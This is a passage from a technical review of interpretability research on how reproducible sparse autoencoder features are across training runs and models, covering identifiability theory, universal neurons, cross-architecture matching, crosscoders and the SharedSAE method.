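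In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, later layers generally have fewer unstable features, although some Pythia models depart from this pattern. Li found a similar trend in the image model DINOv2, where the share of matched pairs that passed his removal test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### When should training find a unique dictionary?

A model is identifiable if enough data determines its parameters, apart from differences that don't matter. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this idea to SAEs. Let f and f′ be the encoders from two independent runs on unlimited data, and D and D′ their decoder matrices. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering of the features, possibly with sign flips, gives a matrix Π for which

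‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every input x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small. So every run must find nearly the same directions and activate them on the same inputs. The features don't have to be meaningful or correspond to anything the network uses.

SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, an older family of methods that mathematicians have proved to have a unique solution under certain conditions. Nelson and colleagues list four such conditions for SAEs: the dictionary must reconstruct the data accurately, the data must cover the possible activations densely, features that are active together must have sufficiently distinct directions, and features must occur in varied combinations.

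The condition on directions is a version of the restricted isometry property. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1 and every sufficiently sparse list of activations z. In other words, any small group of directions must be close to perpendicular. To see why this makes the activations unique, suppose two lists z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, give the same reconstruction. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. If the property holds for lists that long, (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² can't exceed 0, so z and z′ are the same.

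Features need to occur in varied combinations because those that always occur together can't be separated. If a "thunder" feature and a "lightning" feature were active on exactly the same texts, at varying strengths, the data would show only the plane that their two directions span. Many other pairs of directions in that plane would fit the data equally well.

According to Nelson and colleagues, ordinary SAEs fail to meet these conditions in three ways. First, their activations can't be negative, so the dictionary often contains both a direction and its near-opposite, which are almost as far from perpendicular as two directions can be. Second, training doesn't ensure that the directions are distinct enough. Third, the encoder is a single layer, which is generally too simple to find the best sparse combination even for a known dictionary.

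They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different features on the same inputs. Comparing only decoder directions, as most of the experiments above do, can therefore overestimate how much two runs agree. Nelson and colleagues propose a modified SAE that allows negative activations and addresses the other two problems with small changes to the architecture and training. They report that it reconstructs better and is more stable than a standard TopK SAE.

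Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about standard SAEs. They assume that every activation vector is a sparse sum of "atomic" features, with directions that satisfy a similar condition. They then prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms still recovers the most common ones, provided that training gets close to the best possible loss and uses the right number of active features. With room for m features, the guarantee covers any atom whose frequency pᵢ satisfies

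pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common and C is a constant. Under this theory, a new seed changes mainly the rare features at the edge of what the dictionary can hold.

The theory predicts that features in a small dictionary persist in larger ones. About 73% of features in the 4,096-feature Gemini SAE had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. The theory also predicts overlap between SAEs trained on different collections of text, and 26 to 59% of their features matched. Principal components, a standard set of directions that depends heavily on the data, matched at most 15% of the time and usually not at all.

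These results are evidence against the idea that SAE features are just accidents of training. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove that atoms exist, and the results come from two embedding models rather than the internal layers that most SAE research examines. The two explanations of instability also imply different effects of enlarging the dictionary. If unstable features are rare atoms, a larger dictionary with enough training should eventually make them stable. If they are arbitrary axes in a shared subspace, like the directions on the clock, a larger dictionary will divide the subspace more finely but still differently each time.

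### Attempts to make dictionaries more reproducible

Brzozowski and Chung propose aligned training, which restricts the encoder. For a feature with encoder vector w and decoder direction d, they require w·d = 1. The motivation is a single feature that reconstructs a vector x perfectly, so that x = (w·x)d. Then x must be a multiple of d, and substituting x = cd gives w·d = 1. To enforce this, they train a free vector a and set

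w = a + ((1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²) d.

The constraint leaves fewer ways for the encoder and decoder to diverge. In SAEs with 65,000 features trained on Gemma 2 2B, it gave features closer nearest neighbours in the other run throughout training. It also improved reconstruction, which usually worsens as stability increases.

It is less clear how many additional features return. Brzozowski and Chung report similarity as an average, and aligned training nearly eliminates dead features, which made up about 20% of some standard SAEs. A dead feature is unlikely to have a close counterpart, so having fewer of them could raise the average even if the live features were no more reproducible. The tests cover only two small language models.

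Gerasimov and colleagues pool the features of several independently trained SAEs instead of changing how each one is trained. They drop near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 features that reappear most often across runs, and briefly train the result as a new SAE. The new SAE explains almost as much variance as an ordinary one and has far fewer unstable features. It does slightly better on two standard SAE benchmarks and slightly worse on two others.

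Pooling requires training several SAEs, and its features are stable partly because it keeps only those that had already reappeared. During the brief training at the end, some features moved toward directions that reappear less often. Unstable directions must therefore help reconstruction a little, so discarding them all would lose some information.

In 2025, Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs, which restrict the decoder instead, and credited this restriction for their much more stable dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung's test with independent starting points suggests that the stability came from starting all the original runs with the same decoder directions.

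Part of the disagreement is about what a new seed should change. Paulo and Belrose changed the initial weights and kept the data order fixed, while Fel and colleagues changed the data order and kept the initial decoder fixed. Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, where two runs end with similar features, from stabilization, where runs that start out different become more similar during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features. A fixed starting point can still be useful to a team that only wants to get the same dictionary when it retrains.

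Sparse autoencoders can learn different features even when they start from the same weights. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, two ordinary SAEs started with identical weights but were trained on the data in different orders. After training, only 30% of their features matched at a cosine similarity of 0.9.

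## Matching features between different models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on two different models can learn different features because the models differ or because SAE training itself varies between runs. Retraining an SAE on the same model shows how much of the difference comes from SAE training alone. Without that baseline, a match rate between two models is hard to interpret.

A simplified calculation uses the baseline to estimate how many features two models share. Suppose an SAE finds any given feature of its model with probability q, and the second model has a fraction s of the first model's features. Two SAEs on the same model then share a fraction q of their features, and SAEs on the two different models share a fraction s·q. Dividing the between-model rate by the same-model rate gives s. If q is 0.42, as in Paulo and Belrose's comparison of two seeds, and 35% of features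 match between two models, s is about 0.83. This suggests that the models share most of their features, even though only 35% of the SAE features match. In practice, SAEs find some features nearly every time and others hardly ever, so the ratio mainly describes the features that SAEs find reliably.

Different models lack common coordinates and may also differ in depth. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have no obvious pairs of corresponding layers, so researchers have to compare every layer of one with every layer of the other.

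Researchers can match features by their activations instead of their directions, but different tokenizers make this harder. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends Jiralerspong and Bricken's two-model solution to any number of models. Suppose one model splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and another into "unbeliev" and "able". The method starts with "un" and "unbeliev", adds a token to whichever side has less text, and stops when both sides contain "unbeliev". It then compares the activations at the last token of each side and moves on to "able".

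### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in language models that differed only in their seed. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five copies of GPT-2 and correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. With so many candidates, some high correlations will occur by chance, so they computed an excess correlation for each neuron i:

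excess(i) = average over the other models of (maxⱼ corr(i, j) − maxₖ corr(i, k)),

where j runs over the other model's neurons and k over the units obtained by randomly rotating its layers. A rotated unit is a mixture of many neurons. If individual neurons were no more meaningful than such mixtures, the two maxima would be about equal and the excess would be near zero.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they noted that no principled threshold exists. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, at 1.26%, but higher in GPT-2 small, at 4.16%. The models compared had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their seed, which should have made matches as likely as possible. Models that differ in more than their seed will probably share even fewer neurons.

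The universal neurons are unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular letter, one to tokens that follow a comma, and another to medical text. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. A neuron with a good match in one of the other models usually had a good match in all of them.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracks universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appear early and grow in number as training continues, and more than 80% of those found at one checkpoint are still universal at the next. Removing them makes the models' predictions significantly worse.

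The low percentages could mean that the models have little in common or that neurons are the wrong unit of comparison. According to Lan and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) compared SAE features instead of neurons in two small one-layer models and found features that were active on the same concepts in both.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People cite studies of matched features in support of three claims:

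- Both models have the same feature. For example, each has a feature that is active on the names of months.
- The features stand in the same relations to one another. If "March" lies close to "April" and far from "anger" in one model, it does so in the other.
- Both models use the features in the same computation, for example to work out which month comes next.

Correlated activations are evidence only that both models have the feature. Lan and colleagues also tested relations between features. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested both individual features and a computation.

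### Comparing the geometry of paired features

Lan and colleagues suggest that two SAEs can have different features but arrange them in a similar way. They test this in four steps:

1. Pair the two models' features by activation correlation.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five most activating tokens have no keyword in common, and cases where several features share a partner.
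3. List the decoder directions of the remaining features in matching order, and compare the two lists with two similarity scores.
4. Shuffle the pairs many times and check how often a shuffled list scores as high as the real one.

One of the scores, SVCCA, drops directions in which the features vary little and then applies canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The other, representational similarity analysis (RSA), computes the distance between each pair of features within each model and checks whether the two models rank these distances in the same order.

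SVCCA is more lenient than RSA because it allows stretching. Suppose four features lie at the corners of a rectangle that is 1 wide and 3 tall in one model, and 3 wide and 1 tall in the other. A linear map turns one rectangle into the other, so SVCCA gives a perfect 1 if it keeps both directions. RSA gives only 0.5, because two corners that are close together in one model are far apart in the other.

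Lan and colleagues compared layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B. The SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and the RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both are far above chance, but the low RSA score means that the distances between features agree only loosely. The results are therefore better evidence for a common arrangement up to a linear map than for a common geometry.

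The other comparisons included two sizes of Pythia, Gemma 1 with Gemma 2, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B. Middle layers usually scored highest. The two Llama models scored 0.3 on SVCCA at layer 25, a late layer, after filtering left 7% of the pairs. Gemma 1 2B and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 0.84 at layer 12, with about half of the pairs left. The high score is unsurprising because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights.

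Filtering usually left 10 to 30% of the pairs, so the scores cover only a selected minority of features. Requiring a shared keyword also favours pairs that already look alike. Shuffling the remaining pairs tests whether the specific pairing matters, but it can't show how much of the two dictionaries matches.

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features related to a single topic. The table gives SVCCA scores comparing layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 5 of Pythia-160M, and layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

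| Topic | Pythia: features | Pythia: paired | Pythia: shuffled | Gemma: features | Gemma: paired | Gemma: shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
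| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Emotions scored high in both comparisons. Countries came second in Pythia, but in Gemma their score was not significantly better than that of shuffled pairs. Some groups had only 20 or 30 features, so a few good or bad pairs could change the ranking. The table is therefore weak evidence that some topics are more universal than others.

### Why the baseline has to use comparable autoencoders

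Lan and colleagues also compared two SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with different seeds. Their average SVCCA score at the same layer was 0.376, well below the 0.70 for two different Gemma models. But the two Pythia SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs in the main experiments, so the lower score doesn't mean that the Gemma models resemble each other more than Pythia-70M resembles itself. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two SAEs with different seeds scored 0.94 after filtering.

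Same-model scores can therefore range from 0.38 to 0.94, depending on the model and how the SAEs were trained. A fair baseline for comparing two models needs SAEs of the same type, with the same amount of training, on one of those models.

As another control, Lan and colleagues tested how much of the similarity comes from the text by comparing SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights. Only about 1% of pairs passed the filters, and those scored very low. The high scores between trained models therefore seem to depend on what the models learned. Comparing two untrained models would be a more direct test, because it would show how many matches the text alone can produce.

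### A transformer and a Mamba model

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, measured the same-model baseline and the between-model match in one experiment. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token, rather than through attention. The two models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset, so differences in data shouldn't explain a mismatch.

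Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24 layers. They ran a million tokens through both models and recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature at any layer. They then repeated this for two easier comparisons, one between Pythia and a second Pythia model trained from another seed, and one between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

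| What differs from the original | Average highest correlation |
| --- | --- |
| SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Model seed, with new SAEs | 0.76 |
| Architecture, with new SAEs | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAEs on the same model accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1, lowering the average by 0.19. Using another Pythia model lowers it by a further 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. The last figure may be slightly too small, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offers twice as many candidate features.

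Averages could hide features that match well in one model and badly in the other, so Wang and colleagues also compared the results feature by feature. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the highest correlation with Mamba was nearly the same as with the second Pythia model. For 90%, the difference ranged from −0.22 to +0.14. But neurons showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. The best match for a feature in Pythia's layer 5 was usually near layer 10 in Mamba, which has twice as many layers. Wang and colleagues got similar though slightly lower results with RWKV, another architecture that processes text without standard attention.

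These models are small by current standards. Ognev and colleagues studied four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Correlations between the models' features were 1.8 times as high in a dictionary trained on all four models together as they were between separately trained SAEs. Joint training favors features that agree across models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the result suggests that, in these models too, matching separate SAEs understates what the models have in common.

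### Which features fail to match

Wang and colleagues found that the best matches were mostly simple features, such as those active on a single punctuation mark, digit or word ending. They had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from 1, for something like an opening bracket, to 5, for a broad theme such as feelings of togetherness. More complex features tended to have lower correlations with both Mamba and the second Pythia model. The trend was weaker when only the SAE changed.

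A low correlation doesn't always mean that a complex feature is missing from the other model. Suppose two features have activations of (3, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0) on four passages. Their correlation is only 0.33, although they are active on the same two passages. Wang and colleagues found many pairs with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 whose features shared a theme but differed in activation strength. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. They were often active on unrelated pieces of text, and may be noise from training the SAE or the model.

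The average correlation therefore depends on how many simple features a dictionary contains. Matching from Mamba to Pythia gave higher correlations than matching from Pythia to Mamba, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba's larger share of simple features. Comparing each feature's match in Mamba with its match in the second Pythia model largely avoids this problem, because the feature's complexity is the same for both matches.

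Simple features are the least convincing evidence that two models learned the same thing. SAEs find single-token features even in untrained transformers, so some of the highest correlations between features probably reflect the input text rather than what the models learned. Complex features would be better evidence if they matched across models about as well as they match between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds.

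The two studies disagree about early layers. Wang and colleagues found the highest correlations there, whereas Lan and colleagues found low similarity, with no statistically significant similarity in the first layer. Their different measures could explain this. An early feature for commas may have a nearly perfect counterpart in another model, which raises the similarity under Wang and colleagues' measure, but Lan and colleagues discard punctuation features. They also score relations between features rather than individual matches, and report that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Two models can therefore share many features without arranging them in the same way.

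### The same algorithm with different features

Networks can also perform the same computation with different features. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on group operations, such as addition on a clock face and combining reorderings of a list. These tasks are simple enough that the researchers could work out the networks' algorithm and compare it across training runs.

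For addition on a clock with n hours, the algorithm turns each number into an angle. A network chooses a frequency k and represents the number a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/n. It combines the angles of a and b to get the angle of a + b, and then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n).

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. Suppose the clock has five hours and the task is 2 + 4, so the correct answer is 1. The table gives the scores for one network that uses frequency 1 and another that uses frequency 2.

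| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 |

Both networks answer correctly with the same algorithm, but their features don't match. For the inputs 0 to 4, cos(2πa/5) has the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, while cos(4πa/5) has the values 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81. The correlation between these lists is 0. No affine map turns one network's pairs of cosines and sines into the other's, so a stitch fitted by direct matching would also fail.

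Real networks can use several frequencies at once, and different networks may share some of them. For other groups, matrices replace angles, and a network can use a limited set of basic matrix types, called the group's irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues found two of the six non-trivial types in one network trained to combine reorderings of five items. These two accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores, and discarding everything else lowered the test loss by 70%.

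Across architectures and groups, the networks consistently learned this algorithm, but the types of matrix they used, the number of types, and the order in which they learned them varied with the seed and training settings. Chughtai and colleagues take this as evidence against strong universality and describe it as weak universality, meaning that the underlying principles recur but each network applies them differently. Weak universality is a different standard from whether many features recur or whether an affine map connects the latent spaces, and the two clock networks would fail both tests.

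Different networks may not even learn the same algorithm for the same task. Gurnee and colleagues cite work on small networks, by Zhong and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues, showing that several algorithms can solve a single task.

Some language models use the same algorithm but carry it out with different parts. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", a model can predict "Potter" by finding the earlier "Harry" and copying what came next. Transformers do this mainly with two attention heads (components that move information between tokens). One marks each token with information about the token before it, and the other uses these marks to find the token that followed the earlier "Harry".

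Wang and colleagues looked for the equivalent in Mamba by replacing parts of its internal activity with activity from a text in which a different word followed the first "Harry". Replacing the running state at layer 17 lowered the score of the correct next token by 8 to 10 points, compared with little more than 2 for any other layer. From further replacements, they found that a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, combines the two words and writes them into the state one token after "Potter". They don't know why Mamba delays this step by a token. Broadly, both models store a word together with the word before it and look it up later, but Mamba has no attention heads to match with the transformer's.

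Whether the computation is "the same" therefore depends on the level of description. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish several levels, including whether two networks give the same outputs, follow the same steps, or have individual components that do the same job. The transformer and Mamba follow the same steps on this task, but their components do not match.

### Testing whether two networks use a feature in the same way

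Activation correlations and similarity scores for decoder directions do not measure how a model's later layers use a feature. For instance, two models could both have a feature for the number of items in a list, but only one might use it to answer questions about the list. To show that both use it, researchers need to change the activations in each model and observe how its behavior changes.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) compares networks by exchanging activity between them. The method learns a rotation for each network that separates the directions that affect its behaviour from those that don't. It then replaces only the relevant part of one network's activity with the corresponding part from another and checks the resulting behaviour. In one task, a network reads a series of symbols and has to produce the same number of responses. If a network that has read three symbols receives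 the count from a network that has read five, it should produce five responses.

The exchange has to work in both directions, and also between two inputs to the same network. This makes it stricter than ordinary stitching, which only needs to work from source to receiver and can use information that the source itself doesn't use. Grant also trained networks to report the count's remainder after division by four or to round the count to a multiple of three. He found that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task, so two networks that both track a number may not be able to use each other's encoding of it.

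## Training one feature dictionary for several models

Researchers can train a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary on several models at once, which avoids the differences that arise between separate SAE runs. Each model has its own encoder and feature directions, but all the models share the same feature numbering, so researchers don't have to match features after training. If feature 17 is active on the names of months in one model, it should be active on them in the others too.

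### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary of this kind, the crosscoder. They run the same text through every model, so each token gives one activation vector xₘ for each model m. The crosscoder adds up the encoders' outputs to get a single list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(Σₘ Eₘxₘ + b),

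and each model's decoder reconstructs that model's vector from the list, x̂ₘ = Dₘf + cₘ. Training minimises

Σₘ ‖xₘ − x̂ₘ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₘ ‖dₘ,ᵢ‖,

where dₘ,ᵢ is the direction that feature i writes in model m, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The models can have latent spaces of different sizes, since each has its own matrices.

The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's directions in the different models. A feature that writes a direction of length 1 in each of two models adds 2 to the penalty per unit of activation, the same as two separate features that each write to one model. If the penalty used the combined length instead, the shared feature would add only √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty would favor shared features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that crosscoders with the combined length don't produce features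 exclusive to one model.

To find exclusive features, researchers compare the two lengths:

relative norm = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

A value near 0.5 means the feature writes about equally to both models, and a value near 0 or 1 means it writes almost entirely to one. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand features exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Nearly all the shared features wrote similar directions in both models. The directions can be compared here because fine-tuning starts from the base model's coordinates.

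### Selecting features with one model or with all

A crosscoder needs every model's activations to compute f, so studying one model requires running the others too. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025), which compares vision models, avoids this by choosing one model at random for each training batch. The chosen model's encoder produces the feature activations, and each model's decoder has to reconstruct that model's activations from them. After training, each encoder can compute feature activations without running the other models.

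SPARC (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2026) gives each model its own feature activations but selects the active features jointly. According to Ognev and colleagues, it sums each feature's activations across the models, keeps the features with the largest totals, and trains each decoder to reconstruct its own model's activations from the other models' feature activations as well. It first scales every activation vector to length 1, which discards the vector's magnitude. Its reconstructions get worse when only one model selects the features.

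### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE, the method that Ognev and colleagues built for language models, combines these ideas. A training step goes as follows:

1. Align the text across tokenizers, as in the "unbelievable" example, and take each model's activation vector at the end of each matching window.
2. Use each model's encoder to turn its vector into a list aₘ of non-negative numbers, one for each of 32,768 shared features.
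3. Half the time, scale every list to length 1, add the lists, and select the 128 features with the largest totals. The other half, select the 128 largest entries in the list of one randomly chosen model.
4. Set all other entries to zero in every list. The models now have the same active features, but each keeps its own activation strengths.
5. Reconstruct each model's vector from its own list, and also from every other model's list after rescaling it.

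In the alignment in step 1, every tokenizer has a single matching token in 93% of windows. Most failures involve very long numbers or scripts such as Khmer, which some tokenizers split in the middle of a character.

If E(m→m′) is the error in reconstructing model m′ from model m's list, relative to the squared length of the target vector, the loss is

average of E(m→m) + average of E(m→m′) over all pairs with m ≠ m′,

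plus a small term that revives dead features.

The scaling in step 3 prevents the model with the largest activations from determining on its own which features are active. Suppose there are three features and only one may be active. One model's list is (3, 4, 0) and another's is (0, 600, 800). The plain sum is (3, 604, 800), so the third feature is selected, although its value in the first model is 0. Scaled to length 1, the lists are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which add up to (0.6, 1.4, 0.8). The second feature is now selected, and its value is above 0 in both models. Typical activation sizes in the four models that Ognev and colleagues used differ by a factor of about a thousand. Without the scaling, one model accounted for 93% of the total.

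Training with the features selected by one model prepares the encoders to be used alone. When Gemma selected its own features, its reconstruction score was 0.727 with this training and 0.155 without it.

The models share a numbered list of features, but each feature has a different direction in each model. Training links the directions for feature 17, for example, by making the feature active on the same text in every model.

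### Results on four models

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which come from four developers and use four tokenizers. They took activations from a layer about 85% of the way through each model. For comparison, they trained a separate SAE on each model and the earlier shared methods on all four.

The table gives averages over the four models. Preserved prediction measures how well a model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces its own activations. A score of 1 means predictions are as good as with the original activations, and 0 means they are as bad as if every activation vector were the average one.

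| Method | Variance explained | Preserved prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, one model selecting | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, one model selecting | 0.613 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as four dedicated SAEs. SPARC and the crosscoder explain less, and much of the gap comes from Gemma. They explain only about a quarter of the variance in Gemma's activations, compared with around 70% for the other models.

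One model's list of activations can also replace another's. When one model selected the features and a different model's decoder did the reconstruction, the average preserved prediction was 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the target model's own list.

SharedSAE's features have similar activations in different models. When each model selected features on its own, the median correlation between models was 0.785. Dedicated SAEs had a median of 0.428 when every feature was paired with its most correlated counterpart in another model's SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds reached 0.77 with this kind of matching, which is close to SharedSAE's result across four different models.

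### Adding a model to the frozen dictionary

A shared dictionary would save little work if every new model required retraining it. To add a model without retraining the whole dictionary, Ognev and colleagues freeze the original encoders and decoders, run the original text through the new model, and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and constants. During this training, the original models and the new model each select the active features half the time. Since nothing changes for the original models, the existing feature descriptions stay valid for them.

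They tested this by training the dictionary on three of the four models and then adding the fourth. Averaged over the four choices of added model, the reconstructions explained about 98% as much variance as those from the model's dedicated SAE. Each addition took less than an hour on one GPU. The added model's features correlated with those of the original models as strongly as if it had been included from the start.

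The shared dictionary also worked for three models outside the original group. Qwen3.5 2B, in which three of every four blocks use a faster variant of attention, reached 97% of its dedicated SAE's performance. This again required letting the model select features during training; otherwise it reached only 43%. Hunyuan 1.8B, from another developer, and an instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B both matched their dedicated SAEs.

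A simpler approach fits a linear map from the new model's latent space to Qwen3's and then reuses Qwen3's encoder and decoder. For Gemma, this reached 69% of the dedicated SAE's performance, compared with 98% for a newly trained encoder and decoder.

### Do the descriptions carry over?

Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 features, had a language model describe each one from text on which it was active, and scored the descriptions in every model. Only about 17% of the descriptions reached a clarity score of 0.9 in at least one model. SAEs trained on a single model did no better, so the low scores are due more to automatic labelling than to sharing a dictionary between models.

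The good descriptions mostly carried over, with an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models. This average includes the models in which they had already passed, so the average for the remaining models must be lower. In a separate test, the researchers described 90 features once for each model, using only that model's examples. All four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of the features. However, the researchers had picked most of the features partly for their high correlation between models.

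Features with the same description in different models may not affect the models' outputs in the same way. One of the scores, faithfulness, measures whether changing a feature changes the behaviour in its description. It averaged about 0.2, and a feature's score in one model poorly predicted its score in another.

Steering gave somewhat better results. For 12 labelled features, adding the feature's direction to the activations at its natural strength raised the share of generated texts containing the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Random features had almost no effect. Features for broad topics such as geology usually worked in several models, but features that detect a particular kind of word, such as month names, did not make those words appear in more texts from any model.

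### Why joint training favours shared features

One objection to these results is that the training objective favors shared features, so it may produce them even where the models differ. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain how this happens in a crosscoder. Suppose a feature reduces one model's reconstruction error by 5 and adds 3 to the sparsity penalty, so the total loss falls by 2. A feature that does this for two models lowers the loss by 4. When the dictionary has room for only some of the useful features, training therefore favors the shared ones.

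A feature exclusive to one model can compete for a place in the dictionary only by being more useful in that model, for example by responding to several unrelated things. In artificial data with a known mixture of shared and exclusive features, the exclusive ones became unusually active when the dictionary was small, but not when it had plenty of room. In real models, exclusive features were about ten times as active as shared ones, and many had no clear meaning.

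Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on active features doesn't remove the bias, since a shared feature counts once towards the limit but helps reconstruct both models' activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studies models fine-tuned on narrow tasks, such as believing one false fact. The changes from this fine-tuning are rare and small, so they barely affect the reconstruction error, and ordinary crosscoders miss them even when they alter behaviour significantly. Kassem and colleagues added a second loss for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations, which only non-shared features could reduce. With the resulting features, they could strengthen or suppress the fine-tuned behaviour.

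The best evidence of bias for models with different architectures comes from Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). They generated artificial activations for two models from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one model. Every kind of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their remedy, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves some features for each model and prevents them from being used to reconstruct the other model's activations. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive.

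Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B. In the ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so these features still wrote to Qwen. To check exclusivity independently, they translated features into the other model with a linear stitch, steered both models, and had a language model judge how similar the effects were. More of the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive features failed to transfer. They included one in Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. The ordinary crosscoder found only a broad, less exclusive version of the Qwen feature.

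Failure to transfer may also mean the stitch was poor. The researchers also fixed the exclusive share at 5% of the dictionary in advance, so the dedicated crosscoder can find differences but can't measure how much the two models share.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) also conclude that the standard objective overstates sharing. They trained two five-layer language models from scratch on the same text. One was dense, so every token passed through the whole network, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Many of an ordinary crosscoder's features counted as shared by relative norm, but their directions in the two models had cosine similarities near zero.

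The low cosines don't demonstrate false sharing, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy, which forces a chosen set of features to have identical directions in both models. This constraint suits a model and its fine-tuned version better than two models without common coordinates, which may be why the recommended settings worked badly. With adjusted settings, they counted 18,940 shared features, 3,226 found only in the dense model and 910 found only in the mixture of experts.

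Equal norms can mislead for another reason. Suppose one model distinguishes Canada from other countries and a second only recognises that a word names a country. A crosscoder feature for Canada could read from the first model and write the "country" direction in the second. It would reduce the reconstruction error for both models and look shared, although the second model has no feature for Canada. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* that a crosscoder's single list of activations can't show which model makes a feature active.

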